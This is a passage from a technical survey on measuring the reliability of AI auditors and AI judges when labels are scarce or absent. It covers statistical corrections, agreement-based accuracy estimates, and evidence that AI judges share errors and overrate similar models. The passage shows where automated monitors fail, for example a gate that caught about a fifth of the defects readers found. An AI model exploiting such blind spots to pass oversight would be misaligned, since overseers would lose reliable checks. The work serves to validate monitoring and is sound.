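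Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that this factor cannot exceed two when the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. The proof also requires the labels to be a simple random sample and the estimate to be unbiased. The condition that the judge is no better than the model is plausible for tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. For an AI auditor, the evaluated model's score corresponds to the precision of the auditor's flags.

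The limit applies even when a judge agrees with the truth most of the time. If 90% of an auditor's flags are right, a judge that accepts every flag agrees with the truth 90% of the time, but its verdicts have no correlation with the truth and save no labels.

The limit applies to rare violations too, since swapping the names "violation" and "harmless" leaves the correlation unchanged. If a judge classifies fewer records correctly than a program that never reports anything, it can at most halve the number of labels needed. The invented auditor is such a judge, since it classifies 99.1% of records correctly and the program classifies 99.5% correctly. The auditor's ρ² across all records is only 0.26, so using its verdicts would make a random sample of labels as informative as one at most 36% larger.

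In experiments on MMLU, an earlier version of the multiple-choice benchmark, Dorner and colleagues found that the factor stayed below two, often well below, except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped, but the factor remained below two when the evaluated model was stronger.

AI verdicts can save more trusted labels when checking an answer is easier than producing it. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model could make each trusted label worth up to four. A judge may have this advantage on some of an auditor's flags, for instance when the auditor has to search a whole archive and the judge only has to compare two lines. The advantage is least likely on flags that rest on reasoning no available expert can follow, where the auditor may also be stronger than any judge.

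The Rogan-Gladen correction can increase the number of labels needed. Lee and colleagues worked out when it gives a more precise estimate than using the same labels directly. If a judge's recall and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% when half the cases are positive, which is where the requirement is lowest, and about 99.5% when only 0.5% of cases are positive. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

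Choi and colleagues asked the same question in October 2026 with eight AI models, each of which judged the other seven. Of the 56 pairings, 6 saved labels on MMLU-Pro, and none did on a harder benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many labels as checking answers directly. The best pairing, GPT-5.5 judging the small model Llama-3.1-8B, reduced the labels needed by about 31%. These figures leave out the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to label. They also apply to a Rogan-Gladen-type correction, so PPI++ could have needed fewer labels.

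The judge's own cost reduces the saving further. Choi and colleagues derive a break-even condition from the judge's error rates and the price of an AI verdict relative to a human check. Suppose flags are plentiful, 30% are right, and the judge accepts 95% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. If an AI verdict costs 1% as much as a human check, reaching a given precision with the judge costs about 41% as much as direct checking. If a verdict costs 10% as much, that rises to 79%, and above about 17% the judge costs more than it saves. For the weaker judge in the earlier example, direct checking is cheaper even if the verdicts are free.

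### A judge that flagged nothing

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated gate, part of a system that included an AI judge, was supposed to catch faulty conversations, and people read the full transcripts to find what it missed. In the first batch, the gate caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that the readers confirmed (22%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 55%). Across several pooled batches, it caught about 18%. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged none, but readers confirmed 23 separate defects.

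The share reported in that batch is zero, so the numerator of the Rogan-Gladen formula is specificity − 1, which is zero or negative. The estimated defect rate is therefore also zero or negative, whatever the recall. PPI++ would avoid this problem. When a judge gives the same verdict on every item, its verdicts add nothing to the PPI++ formula, which then returns the defect rate that people found in the labelled sample.

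When a gate flags some cases, correcting the flagged rate for the gate's errors can change it substantially. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a gate with recall of 18% to 22% and specificity of 95% to 100% flagged 10% of cases, the true rate would be 29% to 56%. They call this an illustration because they had not measured specificity and had calculated recall per recurring problem instead of per individual case.

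The judge detected much more than the gate reported. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. Of those notes, 114 described faults in the shopping cart or in how the agent confirmed orders. The judge's scoring form had no category for such faults, and the judge marked 113 of them as problems of "brand voice". The gate did not use these scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A validator should therefore calibrate the output that the organisation acts on, and also read the judge's notes before concluding that the judge cannot detect a problem.

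The exact recall may not apply elsewhere, because the conversations came from a test generator that favoured difficult situations and the study covers only one agent. The human readers missed defects too. When two people independently labelled 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with only 8 in common.

### Whether error rates carry over

Every correction in this section assumes that the judge has the same error rates on unlabelled cases as on labelled ones. A random sample makes this reasonable for the 900 checkable flags, but the calibration set contains none of the 300 uncheckable ones, where the error rates may differ.

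Suppose the judge accepts 126 of the 300, or 42%. The share that are right depends on error rates that the validator cannot measure.

| Right flags the judge accepts | Wrong flags the judge accepts | Share of the 300 that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13% | 43% |
| 80% | 28% | 27% |
| 60% | 13% | 61% |

The first row uses the rates from the checkable flags. Its answer happens to be correct in the invented example, where 130 of the 300 flags are right, but the validator would see the same 126 acceptances in all three cases. If precision on the checkable flags is 31.4%, overall precision would be 34% in the first row, 30% in the second and 39% in the third.

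The rates are likely to differ because the features that make a flag hard for people, such as missing records or long chains of reasoning, can also make it hard for an AI judge. Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026) note in *AURA* that AI judges agree less well with people on difficult examples. In the coffee-ordering study, the gate did best on faults visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, and caught almost none that required following the whole conversation.

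Error rates can shift even without an obvious change in difficulty. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) tested predictions of whether AI agents would succeed or fail, using agents whose underlying models were left out of the calibration data. Adjusting for each model's actual failure rate reduced the overall calibration gap for failures from about 11 percentage points to 4, but gaps of 10 to 14 points remained for three combinations of model and outcome. A change in prevalence, which Rogan-Gladen can correct for, therefore explained only part of the error.

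One way to look for such a shift is to sort the labelled flags by difficulty and see whether the judge's error rates change. The measure of difficulty should not come from the judge, but could be the time people needed for each check or the number of documents they had to consult. In the example, the 105 wrong flags in the calibration set might divide like this.

| Time people needed | Wrong flags | Judge accepted | Share |
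|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 35 | 2 | 6% |
| Medium | 35 | 5 | 14% |
| Long | 35 | 7 | 20% |

If the trend continued in a straight line for one more step, the judge would accept about 28% of the wrong flags among the uncheckable ones. This corresponds to the second row of the earlier table, where only 27% of the uncheckable flags are right. The evidence for the trend is weak because the 95% intervals for the short and long checks overlap (2% to 19% and 10% to 36%). A validator who wants to use this test needs to label additional difficult flags and make the same comparison for right flags, since a judge may also reject more of those as they get harder.

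Another test uses flags that people settled with the help of approval records. The validator removes those records and has the judge assess the flags again. Because the truth is still known, the validator can directly measure the judge's error rates without the records. This imitates flags that can't be checked because their records are missing, but not flags that are too difficult for any available expert.

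The validator can also train a program to tell labelled records from unlabelled ones. If it does no better than chance, the two groups look alike, at least in the features it uses. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports such tests on several datasets, scored so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On census data about income, the score rose from 0.61 to 0.86 as the groups became more different, and the gap in their average outcomes widened from 5.5 to 16.5 percentage points. On bank marketing data, the program scored 0.64 to 0.69, but average outcomes differed by only about one percentage point. A high score is therefore a reason for caution, but it does not show how much the difference matters. Even when the score is low, the groups could differ in something the records do not contain.

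If the groups differ, the validator can give more weight to the labelled records that most resemble the unlabelled ones. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of AI judges moved from one subject area to another, sets out two conditions for this. The first amounts to the "missing at random" assumption, and the second is that the labelled group includes every kind of case in the unlabelled group. Uncheckable flags often fail the second condition. For example, if every labelled flag has an approval record, no weighting can make the labelled set resemble the flags without one.

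Even if the judge's error rates are flat across the labeled difficulty levels, they may rise sharply for flags harder than any that somebody managed to label. Intensive checks on a random sample of the 300 would directly measure the error rates for the flags they resolve. For the rest, the validator can report how precision changes with the assumed error rates, as in the table of three cases, instead of giving a single corrected figure.

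## Estimating accuracy from agreement when there are no labels

Prediction-powered inference and the Rogan-Gladen correction need some trusted labels. A validator who has none can instead estimate each judge's accuracy from how often several judges agree on the same records.

Agreement between judges can be used to estimate their accuracy if their errors are conditionally independent, meaning that if we already know whether a record contains a violation, learning that one judge got it wrong doesn't help us predict whether another did. Two such judges will flag the same records more often than chance only if both respond to real violations, and their agreement rises as they get better at recognising them.

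Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, used this idea to estimate the error rates of people who rate patients. According to a review by Walter and Irwig (1988), *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, their example had five anaesthetists grading patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two medical tests are enough to estimate error rates if doctors apply both tests in two populations with different rates of the disease.

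### Counting the unknowns

With two judges, the validator has five unknowns to estimate: each judge's recall, each judge's specificity, and the prevalence. The judges' verdicts on a record can form four patterns: both flag it, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. The shares of records with each pattern add up to 100%, so the validator observes only three independent numbers, which cannot determine five unknowns.

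With R judges there are 2R + 1 unknowns and 2<sup>R</sup> − 1 independent frequencies, so a third judge closes the gap.

| Design | Unknowns | Independent frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one population | 3 | 1 |
| Two judges, one population | 5 | 3 |
| Two judges, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three judges, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four judges, one population | 9 | 15 |

Hui and Walter closed the gap between unknowns and observed frequencies by adding a second population. If the two judges' error rates are the same in both populations, the second population adds three frequencies but only one unknown, its prevalence. Adding populations doesn't help with a single judge, because each one adds one frequency and one unknown.

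### The solution for three judges

Suppose three judges read 20,000 records, of which 2,000 contain a violation. The validator sees only the first two columns of this table.

| Flagged by | Records | Real violations |
|---|---|---|
| All three judges | 625 | 616 |
| Judges 1 and 2 only | 675 | 504 |
| Judges 1 and 3 only | 345 | 264 |
| Judges 2 and 3 only | 235 | 154 |
| Judge 1 only | 1,755 | 216 |
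| Judge 2 only | 1,665 | 126 |
| Judge 3 only | 795 | 66 |
| Nobody | 13,905 | 54 |

Judge 1 flags 17% of the records and judge 2 flags 16%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would flag 0.17 × 0.16 = 2.72% of the records in common. They flag 1,300 records in common, or 6.5%. The difference, 0.0378, is the covariance of their verdicts. The same calculation gives 0.0315 for judges 1 and 3 and 0.0270 for judges 2 and 3.

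Youden's J (recall + specificity − 1) is also the difference between the probability that a judge flags a violation and the probability that it flags a harmless record. If π is prevalence, the truth varies from record to record with variance π(1 − π). Under conditional independence, nothing else links the verdicts, so

covariance of judges i and j = π(1 − π) × J<sub>i</sub> × J<sub>j</sub>

Multiplying judge 1's two covariances and dividing by the third cancels the other judges:

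(0.0378 × 0.0315) ÷ 0.0270 = 0.0441 = π(1 − π) × J<sub>1</sub>²

The square root is 0.21 for judge 1, 0.18 for judge 2 and 0.15 for judge 3. These figures show how the judges compare but not how good they are, because a prevalence of 10% with J values of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 would produce the same figures as a prevalence of 50% with J values of 0.42, 0.36 and 0.30.

The third central moment separates these possibilities. To calculate it, the validator scores each verdict as 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise, subtracts that judge's flag rate, multiplies the three results for each record, and averages over all records. In this example it is 0.01512. In theory it equals

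π(1 − π) × (1 − 2π) × J<sub>1</sub> × J<sub>2</sub> × J<sub>3</sub>

Dividing 0.01512 by 0.21 × 0.18 × 0.15 removes the J values and leaves

(1 − 2π) ÷ √(π(1 − π)) = 2.667

Squaring both sides gives π(1 − π) = 1 ÷ (2.667² + 4) = 0.09, so prevalence is 10% or 90%. If the judges do better than chance, only 10% gives the right sign. Dividing 0.21, 0.18 and 0.15 by √0.09 gives J values of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5.

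The flag rates supply the rest:

recall = flag rate + (1 − π) × J

false-flag rate = flag rate − π × J

The validator can now calculate each judge's estimated accuracy without checking the truth about any record. For judge 1, recall is 0.17 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 80%, and the false-flag rate is 0.17 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 10%, so specificity is 90%. Judge 2 has a recall of 70% and a specificity of 90%, and judge 3 has 55% and 95%. By Bayes' rule, judge 1's precision is 0.10 × 0.80 ÷ 0.17 = 47%.

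### Why the judges must do better than chance

The same table would also result if 90% of records contained violations and the judges were very inaccurate. Judge 1 would then flag 10% of the violations and 80% of the harmless records. Every pattern would be as common as before, because the two accounts differ only in which group of records they call violations. Adding more records or more judges of the same kind would not help tell the two accounts apart.

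Choosing between the solutions requires information from outside the data. *Use of latent class models to accommodate inter-laboratory variation*, a study of genetic testing, notes that the choice is usually easy because a recall of 90% is far more plausible than a false-positive rate of 90%. It is enough to assume that most judges do better than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) fits the Dawid-Skene model to AI judges' verdicts and picks the solution that agrees better with the majority vote.

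Choosing between the two solutions is easy when the judges review all of an organisation's records, because nobody would believe that 90% of them contain violations. It is harder when the judges review only an auditor's flags. For the 1,200 flags in the invented example, the two solutions give the auditor a precision of 33% or 67%, and both are believable. The validator then has to be confident that most judges can tell right flags from wrong ones, which is least certain for flags that no expert can check.

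### Estimating the rates step by step

Real frequencies contain sampling error, so the neat algebra can give impossible answers such as a negative false-flag rate. Dawid and Skene instead looked for the rates that make the observed verdicts most likely. They used the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between guessing the truth and estimating the judges' accuracy:

1. Guess which records contain violations, for example by majority vote. In the table, 1,880 records have at least two flags.
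2. Treat the guess as the truth and calculate prevalence and each judge's error rates. Judge 1 flagged 1,645 of the 1,880, so its recall appears to be 87.5%.
3. Put these rates into Bayes' rule to find the probability of a violation for each pattern of verdicts. For records flagged only by judges 1 and 2, it is 76%.
4. Calculate the rates again, counting each of those records as 0.76 of a violation and 0.24 of a harmless record.
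5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the rates stop changing.

| | Majority vote | After one round | After two rounds | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 9.4% | 8.9% | 8.9% | 10% |
| Judge 1's recall | 87.5% | 84.4% | 83.6% | 80% |
| Judge 2's recall | 81.6% | 76.5% | 74.7% | 70% |
| Judge 3's recall | 64.1% | 59.5% | 58.4% | 55% |

Scoring against the majority vote overstates the accuracy of all three judges because each judge's own vote helps decide the answer it is scored against. EM removes this bias gradually, and Dawid and Skene call it a "slow but sure way" to the most likely rates. It can still stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so it is sensible to run EM from several starting guesses.

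Walter and Irwig applied the same model to three readers who had checked X-rays of 1,692 asbestos mine and mill workers for pleural thickening, a change in the lining of the lungs. They estimated that 5.4% of the workers had it. The readers' estimated recalls were 76%, 64% and 75%, with standard errors of 11, 17 and 12 percentage points, so the first reader's true recall could plausibly have been between 55% and 98%. The estimates of their false-flag rates were much more precise, with standard errors of half a point or less, because about 1,600 of the workers did not have the condition.

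Jung and Lease (2012), in *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels*, tested such estimates on programs that ten research teams had built to judge whether documents were relevant to a query. The programs had labelled 16,758 examples. Jung and Lease estimated the programs' scores from these labels alone and compared the estimates with scores based on 1,000 expert judgments. The two sets of scores correlated highly on three of four measures. However, expectation-maximization (EM) was typically no better than a simpler method that treats the label from a randomly chosen program as the true one for each example, scores all the programs against these labels, and averages the results over 1,000 repetitions. Even where the correlation is high, the estimates could all be too high, because correlation shows only that they rise and fall with the true scores.

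### Using more judges

With ten judges there are 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and each group of three gives a slightly different answer. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) combines them all. It arranges the covariances in a table with a row and a column for each judge, then finds one number per judge so that the product of any two judges' numbers matches their covariance as closely as possible. These numbers correspond to 0.21, 0.18 and 0.15 in the example. The method is called spectral because it finds them with eigenvectors, a standard tool for analyzing such tables. The third moments of all the groups of three then give prevalence, and the flag rates give recall and specificity.

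An alternative to the third-moment method is to try many values of prevalence, work out the error rates each implies, and keep the value that makes all the verdicts most likely. This was more accurate in simulations, but it requires all the judges to be jointly independent, while the third-moment method requires independence only within each group of three. The third-moment method's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so halving it takes four times as many records.

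The simulations used ten judges with recall and specificity between 50% and 80%. The rarer class made up at least 20% of the records, so the simulations did not test the method on rare violations. Jaffe and colleagues also tested it on real data, including 19,000 observations that ten programs had classified as gamma rays or background. They used the estimated error rates to weight the programs' votes, and the weighted vote clearly beat a simple majority vote. It also beat an earlier spectral method in all 30 repetitions, by about 2% on average. This suggests the estimates were useful, but it does not directly measure how close they were to the true recall and specificity.

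### Using rules that connect the verdicts

Judges sometimes answer questions whose answers constrain each other. If one judge reports that nobody ever approved an engineer's access, and another reports that the approval has expired, at least one of them is wrong. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) uses such contradictions as evidence about error rates.

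They tested the method on NELL, a system that learns facts by reading the web. Its classifiers decide whether a phrase names, for example, a city, an animal or a bird. The method uses three kinds of rule:

- A classifier that is not making an error gives the true answer, and one that is making an error gives the opposite.
- If two categories exclude each other, a phrase that belongs to one cannot belong to the other. A classifier that calls a city an animal is making an error.
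- If one category contains another, a phrase in the smaller one must also be in the larger one. A classifier that denies that a bird is an animal is making an error.

A program then searches for the error rates and true answers that break these rules as little as possible. The category rules can also help rule out the mirror-image solution. A phrase can be neither a city nor an animal, but it cannot be both, so swapping "yes" and "no" everywhere would produce contradictions.

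In a test with seven mutually exclusive categories, six classifiers and 553,940 phrases, the estimated error rates were off by about 2.5 percentage points per classifier, compared with 4.0 for majority vote. With eleven categories and a more complicated set of rules, they were off by 3.0 points, compared with 5.1 for majority vote. Platanios and colleagues also ran tests without logical rules. In these, the Dawid-Skene method's estimates for four NELL classifiers were off by 1.8 points each, compared with 0.1 for majority vote, but its estimates on brain-scan data were slightly better than majority vote's.

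An estimation error of 2.5 points would be too large for the invented auditor, which is wrong about only 0.9% of records. The method also estimates one overall error rate per classifier, not recall and specificity separately, so it cannot distinguish an auditor that misses violations from one that raises false flags. Platanios and colleagues name separate estimates as a direction for future work.

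Disagreement between judges can also show that at least one of them is inaccurate. Two judges who disagree about a record cannot both be right, so if they disagree about 30% of records, at least one is wrong about 15% or more. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds on this kind of reasoning to detect when one or more AI judges must have fallen below a minimum standard. The method does not assume that the judges' errors are independent, but it cannot detect errors the judges share.

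### Two judges in two populations

Suppose judges 1 and 2 from the example read records from two departments, with a prevalence of 10% in one and 30% in the other. Judge 1's flag rate rises from 17% to 31%, and judge 2's from 16% to 28%. Each increase equals the judge's J multiplied by the difference in prevalence. The two increases and the covariance in each department together determine both prevalences and both J values, apart from the mirror image.

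Hui and Walter applied their method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, using results from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 people in a study at a sanatorium. The method estimated that prevalence was 2.7% in the first group and 71.7% in the second, and that the Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine 3.1%. In an earlier study of 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3% respectively. These miss rates agree well with the estimates, but the earlier study could not check the estimated false-positive rates because all its patients had the disease.

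In *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, Slote and Lee (2024) applied the method to machine-learning classifiers and compared the results with known labels. In one test, the classifiers tried to detect incomes above $50,000 in census records, with women and men as the two populations.

| Classifier | Estimated recall | True recall | Estimated false-flag rate | True false-flag rate |
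|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 61% | 45% | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| Random forest | 79% | 52% | 1.0% | 9.4% |

All four 95% intervals excluded the true rate. One likely reason is that the classifiers' error rates differed between women and men. At its overall error rates, logistic regression would have flagged about 10% of the women, but it flagged only 5.8%. The same thing could happen if an auditor's flags were split into high-confidence and low-confidence populations. This split is convenient because different shares of the two groups are right, but judges may also find the low-confidence flags harder to assess.

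On breast tumour data, the estimated recalls were 69% and 55%, compared with true values of 79% and 55%. The prevalence estimates for the two groups were less accurate, at 82% and 3.5%, compared with true values of 64% and 12%.

Slote and Lee also ran the method online, updating the estimates as each tumour record arrived. They discarded the first 250 steps because the early estimates were too unstable. After that, the method estimated the average of recall and specificity at 96% for a random forest and 73% for a support vector machine, another type of classifier. The error rates measured with labels imply 84% and 88%, so the method ranked the two classifiers in the wrong order.

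### When the methods work

Hui and Walter's method needs populations with clearly different prevalence. If the two departments had prevalences of 10% and 12%, judge 1's flag rate would differ by only 1.4 percentage points. With 2,000 records from each department, the margin of error on that difference is about 2.4 points, so the validator could not be sure which department had more violations. *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test* describes a study of a parasitic disease in African livestock. The plan was to use live animals and animals at abattoirs as the two populations, but the groups were merged because their observed prevalences were similar, and the analysis relied partly on prior knowledge about one of the tests.

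Violations also must not be too rare. With the three judges from the example and 20,000 records, the margin of error on prevalence is about 0.9 percentage points when prevalence is 10%. When prevalence is 0.5%, as in the invented organisation, the margin is about 0.6 points, which is more than the prevalence. Even if the judges read all 100,000 records, the estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 240 to 760 violations. Slote and Lee acknowledge that very low prevalence needs further work.

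These methods are more promising for the auditor's flags, since a third of them are right. If the three judges review all 1,200 flags, the methods can estimate prevalence among the flags, which is the auditor's precision, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points. That is narrower than the 7.3 points from checking 150 flags by hand, and the estimate also covers the 300 uncheckable flags.

This margin is correct only if the judges' errors are independent, which is often doubtful for AI judges. Medical researchers usually defend this assumption by choosing tests that work in different ways. For example, *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients* argues that its three typhoid tests are independent because they detect different antibodies and antigens. Asking one AI model the same question repeatedly does not produce independent judgments. In *Quantifying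 and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from one model provided only as much information as one or two independent ratings.

A plausible answer doesn't show that the conditions hold. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) describes a test in which the solution for three independent classifiers looked reasonable but put prevalence at 21%, while majority vote gave 45% and the true figure was 40%.

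### Checking that a score responds to safety

A validator who cannot meet these conditions can still test whether a tool's scores respond to real differences. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) does this for SimpleAudit, which compares the safety of AI models where no labelled test exists, such as for public services in Norwegian. One AI model, the auditor, questions the model under test, and another, the judge, grades the conversation.

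Gautam and colleagues first test whether the tool can tell ordinary models from versions altered to stop refusing harmful requests. With reliable auditors and judges, a randomly chosen run of the ordinary model scored higher than a run of the altered one at least 89% of the time. They then test whether scores depend mainly on the model under test. That model had the largest effect, but the choice of auditor and judge also mattered considerably.

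The last check is whether scores stay stable when the test is repeated. For ordinary models, a single run typically differed from the average of ten runs by 8.3 points out of 100, while an average of nine runs differed by 0.9. The second figure is weaker evidence of stability than it appears, because the nine runs were among the ten.

These checks do not estimate precision or recall. A judge that consistently misread one kind of answer could pass all three, as long as it still detected when a model stopped refusing. Gautam and colleagues accept that the checks do not show whether a score reflects safety in actual use. SimpleAudit passed them, as did at least one of the scores from Petri, the auditing agent tested in AuditBench. Gautam and colleagues suggest next testing whether deliberately bad scoring tools fail the checks.

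## What can be concluded when AI judges share errors

Estimates based on agreement assume that the judges' errors are conditionally independent. If AI judges tend to make the same mistakes, those estimates can be badly wrong without any sign of it in the data.

### How shared errors distort the estimates

In the earlier example, three judges with J values of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 read 20,000 records, 10% of which contain a violation. The covariances of their verdicts are 0.0378 for judges 1 and 2, 0.0315 for judges 1 and 3, and 0.0270 for judges 2 and 3.

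Now suppose that judges 1 and 2 make more of their mistakes on the same records, so that they flag 1,700 records in common instead of 1,300. Each judge is exactly as accurate as before, but the first covariance rises by 0.02 to 0.0578. A validator who knows that prevalence is 10% and assumes independence would calculate judge 1's J as

√(0.0578 × 0.0315 ÷ 0.0270 ÷ 0.09) = 0.87

The same calculation for the other judges gives 0.74 and 0.40.

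| | True J | Estimated J | True recall | Estimated recall | True precision | Estimated precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 80% | 95% | 47% | 56% |
| Judge 2 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 70% | 83% | 44% | 52% |
| Judge 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 55% | 46% | 55% | 46% |

The estimates overrate the two judges that share errors and underrate Judge 3, which errs separately. They rank Judge 3 last even though it has the highest precision of the three.

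If the validator doesn't know prevalence either, the estimates are further off. The extra overlap could arise because judges 1 and 2 treat about 900 harmless records exactly like violations, while judge 3 treats them like any other harmless records. The full three-judge method then estimates prevalence at 14.5%, or about 2,900 violations, because it counts the 900 lookalikes as real. Judge 1's estimated precision is 68% instead of 47%. Judge 3's estimated recall falls to 39% because the method counts as misses the lookalikes that judge 3 correctly did not flag.

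These wrong estimates reproduce the frequency of all eight verdict patterns exactly, so checking the model's fit would not reveal the error. Adding a fourth judge would give more pattern frequencies than the model needs to produce its estimates. The extra frequencies can expose a mistake that only some of the judges share, but not one that all of them share.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

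Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and 349 models' answers to a second set of 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first set and 42% in the second. Picking wrong answers at random would have given 33% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did pairs of accurate models, even from different developers. Choosing judges from different companies is therefore not enough to make their errors independent.

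Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so a measure of shared errors has to allow for that. Two independent judges that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A measure called error consistency reports how much of the remaining 18 points they cover:

error consistency = (observed overlap − expected overlap) ÷ (1 − expected overlap)

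The measure would be 0.5 if the judges were both right or both wrong on 91% of items. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended it to use the probabilities models assign to each answer. They found that models' mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and this held for every judge after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged. For example, Qwen2.5-72B scored its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B at 71% and Llama-3.1-70B at 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. An AI judge may likewise overrate an auditor built on a similar model.

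The models in both studies are now old, but the problem persists in newer ones. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no reasoning. They expected the two designs to make different errors. For a decision model called Jev, they took the 12 most confident wrong verdicts from each of seven sets of graded texts, 84 in all, and checked three language models' verdicts on the same items. The language models repeated Jev's wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

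Some of these "errors" may be disputable labels. Where several people had rated the text, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about. On all seven sets, the judges also agreed with one another more than with the human labels, which could happen if the human raters followed conventions missing from the judges' instructions. Either way, a validator who relies on agreement among judges has the same problem, because the judges converge on something other than the reference standard.

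Most of this evidence concerns questions with more than two possible answers. On yes-or-no questions, two wrong judges always agree, so the test is whether they are wrong about the same items more often than chance would predict. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026), GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 labelled 1,000 chatbot responses as toxic or not. Experts had found 650 of them toxic. If the models' errors were independent, their individual error rates would imply about 30 toxic responses that all three missed and about one harmless response that all three flagged. The actual counts were 92 and 15.

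Applying the three-judge method to the published frequencies of these verdicts shows what the shared errors would have cost a validator with no labels.

| | Estimated without labels | Measured with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses that are toxic | 51% | 65% |
| GPT-4's recall | 97% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's recall | 87% | 66% |
| Claude-2's recall | 43% | 35% |

As with capture-recapture, all three recalls are too high, since the method cannot count toxic responses that every model misses.

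### Asking one model repeatedly

Errors overlap most when the "judges" are repeated answers from one model. If ρ is the correlation between two answers about the same item, then n answers carry as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. When ρ is 0.8, no number of answers is worth more than 1.25.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* tests how shared errors affect accuracy estimates. Seven AI models each judged 250 answers to reasoning questions ten times under each of three sets of instructions. The study analysed an easier, balanced set of items and a harder set separately, giving 42 settings. The standard statistical model for such data assumes that the ten verdicts on an item are independent, given whether the answer is actually correct. Its 95% intervals for the rate at which a judge accepts wrong answers contained the value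 based on human labels in none of the 42 settings. In every setting, it also underestimated the sum of that rate and the rate at which the judge rejects correct answers, by a median of 31 percentage points.

The verdicts cluster at none out of ten and ten out of ten. Independent verdicts would do so only if the judge hardly ever erred. Because the standard model assumes independence, it gives a high estimate of accuracy even if the judge is only consistent.

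The study's remedy is a beta-binomial model, which gives each item its own chance of acceptance. The model allows for wrong answers that the judge nearly always accepts, and it estimates ρ along with the error rates. Reliable estimates require at least five verdicts per item. The model's intervals contained the human-based rate of false acceptance in 19 of 21 settings on the balanced set and 12 of 21 on the harder one. Seven of the nine failures on the harder set came from judges that did no better than chance, which violates the model's assumption that judges beat chance.

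Much of the improvement comes from reporting more uncertainty. On the balanced set, the new intervals averaged about 53 percentage points wide, compared with 4 for the standard model. The correction also weakens as the correlation rises. In simulations with ten verdicts per item, a true total error of 25% and a ρ of 0.9, the beta-binomial estimate was still about 19 points too low on average, and its intervals contained the true value only 36% of the time. Several of the real judges had correlations near 0.9.

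The beta-binomial model can separate shared error from accuracy only because it assumes a particular shape for the variation between items. If a judge accepts a certain kind of wrong answer every time, its ten verdicts on such an answer look the same as ten verdicts on a right answer.

### Modelling which judges err together

When the judges are different models, some pairs may share more errors than others. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, describe this with a model that physicists devised for magnets. Write v<sub>j</sub> = 1 if judge j flags a record and 0 if it does not. The probability of a pattern of verdicts is then proportional to

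exp(sum over judges of h<sub>j</sub>v<sub>j</sub> + sum over pairs of w<sub>jk</sub>v<sub>j</sub>v<sub>k</sub>)

The number h<sub>j</sub> sets how readily judge j flags records. The coupling w<sub>jk</sub> is positive if judges j and k flag the same records more often than their separate tendencies imply, and zero if they are independent. The most flexible version uses one set of numbers for violations and another for harmless records.

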